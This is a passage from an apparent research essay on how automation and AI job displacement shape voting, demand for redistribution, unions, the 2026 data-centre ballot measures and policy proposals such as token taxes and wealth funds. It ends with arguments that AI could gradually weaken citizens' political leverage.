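New technology neither ruins most workers nor makes them rich. *Neither Left-Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) combined British surveys that followed the same workers for years with data on how fast each industry adopted digital technology. Workers with moderate or high education generally benefited as their industries went digital. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives and the party in government. Anelli and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the research, which found that workers who lost out were more likely to support UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union.

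Elections will understate discontent if winners vote and some losers stay at home. This may be one reason decades of automation changed governments less than the damage to particular towns might suggest. The difference in turnout also makes it risky to apply the robot studies to AI. Gallego and colleagues use the term "ordinary winners" for skilled employees who work with computers, and AI may affect many of them. It could strengthen support for the existing order if it raises their pay, but if it threatens their jobs, governments could lose some of their most reliable supporters, who are also in the habit of voting.

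### Whether the strain endangers democracy

A swing of one or two points does not by itself endanger democracy, and its importance depends partly on the electoral system. Under proportional representation, two more points give a radical party a few extra seats, while in an American presidential election the same swing can decide who runs the government. None of the studies of robots and votes was designed to examine what the winners then do with power.

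Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with how democracy worked in their country and less confident that they could influence politics. These attitudes are warning signs, but dissatisfied citizens may want to improve democracy, as the American Populists of the 1890s did when they campaigned for directly elected senators.

Research on democratic decline deals with inequality rather than automation. Rau and Stokes (2025) compared many countries in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* and found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where elected leaders would weaken democratic institutions. Rich and long-established democracies were also at risk if they were very unequal.

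This is a correlation, and unequal countries differ from more equal ones in many other ways, including how divided they are and how well their courts and civil services work. Inequality also changes slowly, so most of the evidence probably comes from differences between countries. The correlation is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if AI quickly made a fairly equal country much less equal.

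Displacement may also lead to instability through government budgets. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more unrest, such as riots, demonstrations and general strikes, after governments cut spending. They concluded that recessions were not the main factor. Governments do not choose their cuts at random, so this is also a correlation, but it is consistent with the more detailed evidence on Brüning's Germany. The finding would matter if AI reduced tax revenue from wages just as more people needed benefits, and governments responded by cutting spending. A government that could tax the profits from AI would be under less pressure to make those cuts.

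Bell and Korinek's feedback loop depends on several of these steps. They think mass displacement by AI could leave a country stuck with much greater inequality and citizens who have little political influence. Rau and Stokes's correlation supports the link from inequality to weaker democracy. The link from weaker democracy to greater inequality is harder to support, since democracies have not consistently reduced inequality.

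One part of the argument, about elite influence, does not depend on how displaced workers vote. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, the cost of training and running AI has already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

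## What workers at risk of automation ask governments for

Radical-right parties gained more votes from automation than parties that promised redistribution did. But because people vote on many issues at once, election results do not show what they want governments to do about lost jobs, whereas researchers can ask them directly in surveys.

### Redistribution as insurance

People who might lose their jobs have a reason to want generous benefits as insurance against lost income. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, tested this idea using survey responses from 64,639 people in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the government should reduce income differences.

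The measure of automation risk depends on how much of an occupation consists of routine tasks, which a computer can perform by following fixed steps. It is the logarithm of the occupation's routine content minus the logarithms of its manual and abstract content, rescaled so that the average occupation scores 0. Office clerks scored highest, at 2.24, and general managers scored lowest, at −1.52, just below drivers.

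People in more routine occupations were more likely to support redistribution, even among people of similar income, education and age, but the link was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation risk went with a rise in support of about 0.05 points, from an average of 3.66. Even the difference in risk between general managers and office clerks corresponds to only about 0.16 points. By comparison, women scored 0.21 points higher than men.

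The link between automation risk and support for redistribution was stronger among people with higher incomes, who have more to lose. If unemployment benefit is €15,000 a year, a clerk who earns €20,000 would lose €5,000 by becoming unemployed, while one who earns €50,000 would lose €35,000. In the survey, each extra point of risk added 0.026 points of support for redistribution among people with half the average income and 0.059 points among those with 175 percent of it.

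Better-paid people still wanted less redistribution overall, but the estimated gap in support between high and low earners was only about half as wide among office clerks as among general managers. Thewissen and Rueda see a possible coalition here between low-paid workers in safe jobs and well-paid workers in routine ones.

These are correlations, and people choose their occupations. If cautious people avoid jobs at risk of automation, the survey would understate the effect of that risk. Clerks might also differ from managers in their general attitude to the state, but this is less likely because routine work did not predict trust in the police or the legal system.

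*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) casts more doubt on the link. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of the same title, workers' objective risk did not predict support for either compensating workers through redistribution or slowing technological change. The researchers suggested that people may not connect automation with redistribution because they seldom hear the two linked in public debate. Politicians have done little to make the connection since. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found that compensation made up 2.3 percent of the responses to AI and work it identified in speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026.

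### Telling people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether people who had not thought about the threat of automation would want more help once they were told about it. The information changed participants' beliefs about the threat to American jobs but did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

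Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar experiment on AI with 2,440 American adults. Participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Three groups read that this would happen in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because the later date was easier to believe. The survey took place in March 2024, and a near date might be more convincing now.

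In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, using generative AI had more effect than reading about it (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*). Participants who used it felt more positive about it and became more supportive of progressive social policy. They felt no more at risk themselves, so a desire for insurance against losing their own jobs cannot easily explain the increased support. They may have been thinking of other people's jobs.

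Average support for a policy can also stay the same when some people come to favour it and others turn against it. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced these concerns. How it changed the policies people wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

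*Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that in one experiment, fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Olson's theory of collective action suggests that many of them would not join, and would rely on others to do so.

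The experiments' results are too mixed to rule out an effect. Most of the changes were small, which is unsurprising because people had already heard a lot about technology, and a few paragraphs on a screen are much easier to ignore than a redundancy notice.

### How the cause of a layoff changes the remedy

People may also want different help depending on why the jobs disappeared. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, showed American participants a made-up news story about a garment factory that was about to close. The consequences for workers were always the same, but the story gave one of six causes:

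- falling demand for the product
- new labour-saving technology
- mistakes by management
- a move of production to a rich country
- a move to a developing country
- a move to a developing country with poor labour standards

A control group read about changes at the factory that eliminated no jobs. Participants then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or restrict imports. The analysis covers 5,685 people who took the survey in summer 2018.

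In the control group, most of those who wanted the government to act preferred financial help to import restrictions. Reading about a closure raised support for financial help by at most 10 percent and support for import restrictions by between 20 and 200 percent. These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because few people wanted restrictions to begin with. If 60 percent favoured financial help and 10 percent favoured restrictions, a 10 percent rise in support for help would add as many people as a 60 percent rise in support for restrictions. But the largest increases in support for restrictions are too big for this to explain.

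Support for trade restrictions was highest when production in the story had moved abroad, and it was six percentage points higher when the country was Cambodia rather than France. But support also rose when new technology was the cause in the story, even though a tariff does not stop a factory from automating.

Bad management was the exception, increasing support for financial help but barely increasing support for restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik attribute this to people's reluctance to reward the managers responsible. Replacing staff with AI software is also a management decision, and if the public sees it that way, it may be more willing to pay the displaced workers directly. However, nobody in the experiment read about AI, and the participants were volunteers who earned a dollar for a short online task.

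### Misdirected blame

The demand for tariffs after a story about technology is an example of misdirected blame, in which people threatened by machines turn against foreign workers or immigrants. A similar pattern appears in the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. Only three of 3,650 answers to its 2016 question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers in occupations with a higher estimated risk of automation were more opposed to free trade agreements and immigration, even among people with similar education, income, party loyalties and attitudes to other ethnic groups.

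The link between automation risk and opposition to trade also held among teachers, firefighters, restaurant servers and others whose work cannot be imported, so direct competition from imports cannot fully explain it. This supports the idea of misdirected blame but does not settle it, because imports can still hurt a server if laid-off factory workers apply for restaurant jobs, and the survey did not ask these workers what they blamed for their insecurity. People who still had jobs in occupations that were already highly automated were, if anything, more favourable to free trade.

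Zhang's experiments suggest that giving people the facts does not correct misdirected blame. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants who saw evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs did not change their views on trade or immigration. Di Tella and Rodrik's participants also had the facts, since the story gave technology as the cause of the closure.

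Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that people care about which groups gain as well as how much they themselves lose, an explanation that does not depend on ignorance. When a company moves production abroad, foreign workers visibly benefit, but automation does not benefit any such group of outsiders. But the Luddites resented factory owners more than machines, and AI may provoke similar resentment if people come to see its owners as outsiders who benefit.

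### When a job is worth more than its pay

Tariffs also appeal because they promise to save the job, whereas benefits replace only some of the pay. In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind examined how much people would lose besides pay. The survey, supported by DeepMind, covered 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026.

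Jacobs classified 6,224 workers by what they valued most about work. The survey also asked whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising to 120 percent. About three-quarters of all workers would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120 percent.

Only the British survey, which covered 1,498 classified workers, included questions about redistribution and corporate power. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations their views moved towards redistribution for each one-standard-deviation increase in their belief that AI would replace their job.

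| Most valued part of work | Share of classified workers | Refused 120% of salary | Shift towards redistribution (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 23% | 0.06, not significant |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 0.02, not significant |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 0.12 |
| Status | 17% | 17% | 0.14, borderline |

Workers who cared most about pay were the most favourable to redistribution to begin with, but their support hardly varied with their fear of AI. Among those who valued community or status, support was modestly higher for workers who feared AI more. This would make sense if they expected to lose something their savings could not replace, although it is odd that they would then ask for money.

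The differences between the groups are not reliable, because none was statistically significant and the British sample contained fewer than 170 people who cared most about status. When Jacobs instead looked at people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, the shift towards redistribution appeared among workers who valued purpose or pay. The safer conclusion is that fear of AI is at most weakly linked to support for redistribution in Britain.

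The groups also depend on a judgement about how to handle ties. Almost a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to more than one aspect of work, and Jacobs assigned them to the group for the less common priority. As a result, many people who valued pay as highly as anything else ended up in another group.

Fear of AI was more clearly linked to how much workers wanted to be paid to leave. Among those who would accept some offer, workers asked for two to four percentage points of salary less for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought AI was to replace them. Workers who expect to lose their jobs anyway may settle for less. Pessimists may also both fear AI and ask for little, and Jacobs does not claim to know which explanation is right.

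### Before and after losing a job

Jacobs's survey questions were hypothetical, so people could refuse 120 percent of their salary without losing any money, and Jacobs acknowledges that they may exaggerate their attachment to work. People also have trouble imagining that they will be the ones who lose out. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

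Unemployment seems to change views on redistribution more than the risk of it does. In Thewissen and Rueda's data, unemployed people scored about 0.14 points higher on support for redistribution than similar people with jobs, more than twice the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in automation risk. But this compares different people, and those who lose their jobs may already have held different views.

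Panel surveys avoid that problem by questioning the same people before and after they lose work. The political scientist Yotam Margalit followed a national sample of Americans for four years around the 2008 financial crisis. Those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, and the change was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. The added support mostly disappeared as people's employment situations improved.

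The layoffs in that period came mainly from a recession, and people might react differently to losing their jobs to a machine. If the pattern holds for AI, demand for redistribution could rise quickly after layoffs, even if it had not appeared in earlier surveys, and would last longer if new jobs were hard to find. That demand might still have little effect on elections if the people laid off stop voting, as workers who dropped out of routine jobs tended to do in Kurer's study.

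## AI and jobs as a political issue, 2023 to December 2026

If losing a job changes people's politics more than fearing job loss does, the politics of AI should depend heavily on how many people have lost jobs to it. By December 2026, AI was unpopular with American voters, but official statistics showed no sign of mass unemployment.

### Jobs lost, cuts announced and losses forecast

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by 1 million over the same period. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the rate dropped even though about as many people had jobs as before. An economist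 quoted by Carbonaro cites ageing and immigration as reasons for the smaller supply of workers.

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. This was mainly because employers hired less, as in Dominski and colleagues' data. The gap narrows after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they call their results descriptive.

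European evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but that firms using AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports fewer career starters in exposed occupations and stable employment overall.

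Reduced hiring has not clearly raised unemployment among graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Some young people may have taken other work or stayed in education. Three months of survey data could also be too limited to detect a modest rise.

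Companies' announcements suggest that AI is playing a growing role in job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks planned cuts and the reasons employers give for them. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160 percent on a year earlier and 21 percent of all cuts, according to the CFi.CN news item *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is fewer than one cut per thousand people in the labour force. Total announced cuts fell 41 percent to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

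These announcements are a poor measure of jobs already lost. Some cover future cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Companies may also prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. But the count misses firms that cut jobs without announcing it and beginners who were never hired.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the whole labour force would be about five million people, far more than the roughly 214,000 AI-related cuts announced since 2023. But the survey figure is based on fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go. The five million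 estimate also looks high next to the 3.3 million people who lost jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025, although that total includes only those who had held their jobs for at least three years.

Forecasts range much more widely. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 percent, and 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. They disagreed more about the effects of capable AI on the economy than about how capable AI would become. The political scientist Andrew Hall reports both forecasts in his May 2026 Free Systems essay, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

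### Many people worry, but few put AI first

In a February 2026 survey cited in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026), only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Very few Americans named AI as their main concern. When Fox News asked in April 2026 what issue mattered most to them, at most 1 percent can have answered AI, according to Hall's reading of the results. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, acknowledges that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of important problems, but predicts that it will be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election.

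Polls around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 differed widely on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, as Lundry (2026) shows in *Data Center Doldrums*. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but 90 percent said the same about government corruption and 89 percent about the cost of living. When TrueDot asked voters to choose a single issue, 3 percent chose data centres, which ranked 14th out of 15.

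OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and might welcome that result, but the poll also included a useful experiment. TrueDot asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said they had. Voters will often say an issue influenced them if the wording of the question suggests that it did. AI seems to have mattered to a substantial minority of voters in 2026, but as one concern among several.

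### Union contracts and strikes

Unions have more specific demands. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants employers to disclose their use of AI and to guarantee that it will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. It also wants a ban on automated hiring, firing and discipline. National Nurses United, with more than 225,000 members, insists that hospitals get union approval before introducing any technology that affects patient care.

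Some unions have won part of what they asked for. Garekar reports that the Communications Workers of America won contract terms requiring employers to be open about automated surveillance. The NewsGuild, part of that union, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news website Politico to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had been producing reports full of errors without editorial review.

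Strikes have also led to limits on AI and automation. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract barred studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts but let writers use it if the studio agreed. In October 2024 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and port automation, and their next contract restricted automated equipment.

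Both groups could halt valuable work by striking, as the Pacific longshoremen could in 1960. Most workers in exposed office jobs have no union, and young people looking for a first job have no employer to strike against. A contract that protects existing staff may even encourage a company to save money by hiring fewer beginners. The Pacific dock agreement similarly shifted part of the burden onto newcomers.

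### Why voters rejected data centres

Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, were the most visible target of opposition. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states in November. Lundry counts 47, 21 of them in Ohio, and reports that voters favoured restrictions in all but one of the 47. Of roughly 260,000 votes, 73 percent favoured restrictions. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

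Higher power bills seem to have been voters' main worry about data centres. In a nationwide TrueDot poll, 23 percent of voters chose higher electricity bills as their concern, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. None of these options was specifically about jobs, though some people who chose harms from AI may have been thinking of jobs. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) stresses utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years.

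Voters also objected to how officials had made the decisions. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among their concerns. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings that the city council had approved, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a Texas sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion. Democrats who campaigned against such projects won the Texas races for governor and senator. They also campaigned on many other issues, so their victories do not show how many votes this one changed.

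New Jersey voters opposed data centres more when the sites were closer to home. They split evenly, 40 percent to 40, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. One would expect this pattern if people mainly disliked having a large industrial building nearby. Fear of losing a job to AI would not produce it, because a model can do someone's work from a data centre a thousand miles away.

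Job fears could still have added to the anger at data centres. Data centres offer few permanent jobs to make up for their drawbacks, and people worried about AI have no ballot measure on layoffs, so they might vote against a data centre instead. In 1812, when food was expensive, many people whose work wasn't threatened by machines joined attacks on them. A good test would compare how people in more and less exposed occupations voted in the same town, but local vote totals aren't broken down by occupation.

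### Whether anxiety has become backlash

Hall argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but that no real backlash had begun, by which he meant concrete demands for punitive policies. He used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years, and found that most dealt with immediate problems such as child safety and schools. The bills about work were modest. Democrats mainly wanted to limit surveillance and automated decisions about staff, while Republicans preferred to collect data and plan for changes in the workforce.

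Hall predicted that a real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public blamed AI, though he calls this threshold arbitrary. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise before the 2028 election could lose the Republicans about two points. A loss of that size would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. But the estimates come from periods when unemployment usually rose as the economy weakened, whereas AI might raise unemployment during a boom.

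The unemployment rate could also miss much displacement. Suppose four people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed. If four more lose their jobs and keep looking, the rate rises from 4 to 8 percent. If those four stop looking instead, the labour force falls to 96 and the rate is only 4.2 percent. People might be angry in either case, and so might parents whose children can't find a first job. Hall himself cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves.

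Other writers think a movement has already formed. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes one centred on Ohio, and Garekar reported in June that public anger was spreading. The November votes support them on data centres. Bans and moratoriums are concrete and punitive, so by Hall's definition there has been a backlash against part of the AI industry, without any rise in unemployment. Hall had anticipated an objection of this kind, citing an argument that opposition to data centres was more about local development than about AI. The evidence on voters' reasons largely supports that argument. His prediction about a backlash over jobs remains untested, because unemployment has fallen and there has been no surge in layoffs to blame on AI.

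### Where exposed workers live and how they vote

Of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, according to *The political geography of AI exposure* by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings attributes this to the kinds of work people do there. Those 62 counties have three-quarters of the top 100's population, Fortune (2026) reports. County results cannot show how exposed workers voted, but another study cited by Brookings found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to hold exposed jobs.

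Robots, by contrast, were concentrated in manufacturing areas that swung towards Donald Trump. Further Democratic gains in large cities that already vote Democratic would change few results, though discontent there could influence the party's primaries. Suburbs in closely divided states may matter more. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University calls the exposed suburbs around big American cities the "Wired Belt". He told Fortune (2026) that their workers could become a stronger political force than any in recent decades if they organised properly.

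That condition is hard to meet. These workers have education and political connections, but they are spread across many employers and professions, and each could leave the organising to others. They also may not be the first to lose their jobs. Hall cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who argue that complex jobs are harder to automate completely because they combine many tasks, so simpler jobs may go first even if AI is worse at the tasks they involve.

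### What parties propose in 33 parliaments

Parties outside the United States have also been slow to take up job displacement. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million parliamentary speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 and used a language model to find and classify 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model's judgments of which speeches were relevant closely matched those of human coders. By 2026 a third of speeches about AI or automation concerned work, up from 18 percent in 2023, but these were still less than 1 percent of all speeches.

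Investment and other support for adopting AI made up 55.2 percent of the responses that speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation 2.3 percent. The compensation figure may understate interest in redistribution, because the study counted robot taxes as regulation even though a government could use the revenue to compensate workers.

The parties disagreed mainly over whether AI threatens workers at all. About nine in ten speeches by the radical left that took a clear view described a threat, and restriction was its most common response. Greens also tended to describe a threat but were evenly divided between restriction and support. Social Democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often and leaned towards support.

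Radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity about as often as conservatives and liberals did. This is surprising, because the workers most exposed to robots have tended to support the radical right. Those parties may win votes from people harmed by AI without opposing it, by talking about immigration and national decline as they did with robots. However, this evidence comes from speeches rather than votes or party programmes, and positions could change quickly if many people lost their jobs.

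### Who would pay for redistribution

AI companies have been more specific about redistribution than most parliaments. In an industrial policy paper of April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, a robot tax and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. Anthropic had suggested several ideas in October 2025. Hall summarises both companies' proposals, and Garekar reports proposals from politicians in Washington.

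| Proposal | How it would work | Who has raised it | Who would pay at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or token tax | A charge on computing power, or on each token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes | Anthropic; Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax data centres | AI companies or data centre owners |
| Robot tax | A charge on employers that replace workers with machines | OpenAI | Employers that automate |
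| Public wealth fund | The state holds investments and spends or shares out the returns | OpenAI, Anthropic, Senator Bernie Sanders | AI shareholders, under Sanders's bill |
| Government stakes | The state owns part of each AI company and receives dividends | President Trump planned to discuss them with AI firms in June 2026 | Taxpayers if the state buys the shares, existing owners if it takes them |
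| Basic income | Everyone receives the same regular payment | Andrew Yang, in his 2020 presidential campaign | Mainly consumers, under Yang's sales-type tax |
| Adjustment assistance | Workers displaced by AI receive income support and retraining | Anthropic | Taxpayers, unless a special levy funds it |

A company that pays a token tax can raise its prices, so some of the burden would fall on customers, including small firms and schools. A company would also owe a tax on computing whether or not it made a profit. Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he presented in June 2026, would instead impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock. This would be harder to pass on to customers, but investors might put less money into new companies if they expected the government to repeat the tax. The fund's income would also depend on the success of the companies that displaced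 the workers.

The choice of transfer matters as much as the choice of tax. If AI companies sell $300 billion of services a year in the United States, a 10% tax on those sales would raise $30 billion, assuming the tax doesn't reduce sales.

| Use of the money | People paid | Annual cost | Share covered by the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 a year for every adult | About 270 million | $3.24 trillion | 1% |
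| $30,000 for each extra unemployed person after a two-point rise | About 3.45 million | $103.5 billion | 29% |
| $30,000 for each AI-related cut announced in January–November 2026 | 142,393 | $4.3 billion | All of it |

The tax would therefore cover targeted help at the present scale of announced job cuts, but almost none of the cost of a basic income. It would also fall short in a severe downturn. If each of the 3.45 million people in the second row had paid $10,000 a year in tax on their wages, the government would lose $34.5 billion, more than the new tax would raise.

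The difficulty with targeted help is deciding who qualifies. Anthropic bases its proposal on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign competition. Workers would have to show that AI caused their job loss, and employers have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it. Injured German workers faced a similar burden of proof before 1884. Paying everyone who loses a job would avoid disputes over the cause but cost more.

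When Hall reviewed legislation in May 2026, legislators had enacted nothing close to these plans. He found no state or federal bill that combined populist measures with an expectation of displacement on the scale AI companies predict. Sanders's proposal followed within weeks, but it was still a long way from becoming law. Existing help has shrunk. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and Darrell West of Brookings told Garekar that the Trump administration had cut federal retraining programmes. The data centre restrictions that voters approved in November do not transfer any income to displaced workers.

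### Whether companies can write the settlement

Hall doubts that the companies' plans can succeed. He argues that people accept a settlement when they have fought for it, and that an offer from the firms causing the disruption will look like an attempt to protect their position. If large job losses come, he expects voters to demand measures that go much further than a shorter working week and a wealth fund, such as bans on AI in some industries and a right for workers to veto automation.

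American history partly supports Hall. Pressure from Huey Long and the Townsend movement helped pass the Social Security Act of 1935, but planners wrote it, and the sit-down strikes he also mentions came later. Germany's social insurance fits his argument less well, because Bismarck imposed it over the opposition of socialist deputies and it lasted. Rulers in both countries were worried about popular movements, so pressure seems to have mattered more than who drafted the plan. The companies' proposals might serve as drafts for a later government, even if voters reject the companies as negotiators.

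Hall would prefer AI companies to publish better data on how their products affect jobs, and to commit to sharing profits or compensating workers if measured unemployment reaches a set level. The plan would avoid paying for a crisis that may never come. For the reasons above, it would need a better measure than the unemployment rate alone. The commitment would also need to be legally binding in advance, since a company facing large payouts would have a strong reason to dispute the figures. Congress would have to pass such a law while unemployment was low and few voters were asking for it.

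## Whether gradual loss of influence delays resistance

If a government waits until voters demand help, they may by then have less power to insist on it. Several writers on AI expect ordinary people to lose political influence even in countries that still hold elections. If the loss is slow, people might also put off resisting it until resistance no longer works.

### Why governments need their citizens

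*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests for two reasons. People deliberately put pressure on them, for example by voting, and governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a motive to provide schools and keep the public reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because every state so far has had it.

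AI could remove rulers' need for their citizens' cooperation. If machines did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits of AI. If machines also did the policing and fighting, rulers would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose little by ignoring the result, and they might depend on AI to write and even explain the laws. This would be gradual disenfranchisement, a slow loss of political influence while the right to vote remains. Kulveit and colleagues use the wider term "gradual disempowerment", which includes losing influence over the economy and culture, and they think it could end in human extinction.

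*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts the same argument in terms of incentives. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten a leader's hold on power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first motive and weaken the second. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because it will not run out and could also replace soldiers and civil servants.

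Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar view by reviewing explanations for the rise of democracy. He concludes that elites shared power partly because they needed educated workers and large armies, and that automation threatens both reasons. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, since countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is a weak test, because the rulers who gave way in 1832 and 1918 were worried about crowds, strikes and revolutions abroad rather than private gun ownership. If fear did matter, the outlook is worse than he concludes, because he also expects AI surveillance to make revolts easier to prevent, though he allows that cheap autonomous weapons might reach rebels too.

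### What they say about speed

None of these works argues that resistance will fail because the change is slow. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the change and still be unable to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, win favourable rules and profit further. Drago and Laine leave the speed open, writing that most people's loss of power could be "gradual—or sudden". Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, suggests that democracies may decay slowly rather than go out "with a bang", but does not say that this would keep people quiet.

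*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI models process, comes closer. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. This implies a deadline, but one that would exist whether the change was fast or slow.

The claim that a slow loss delays resistance until it is useless is therefore an additional one. It is true only if a slow loss produces later or weaker protest than a fast one, and people's leverage shrinks while they wait.

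### How a slow loss might delay protest

Gradual change may offer no single event to rally around. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence through many small shifts, without any one dramatic advance in AI. In Kuran's theory of revolutions, discontented people stay quiet until something convinces them that others are about to act, so they could stay quiet for longer if there is no obvious moment to act.

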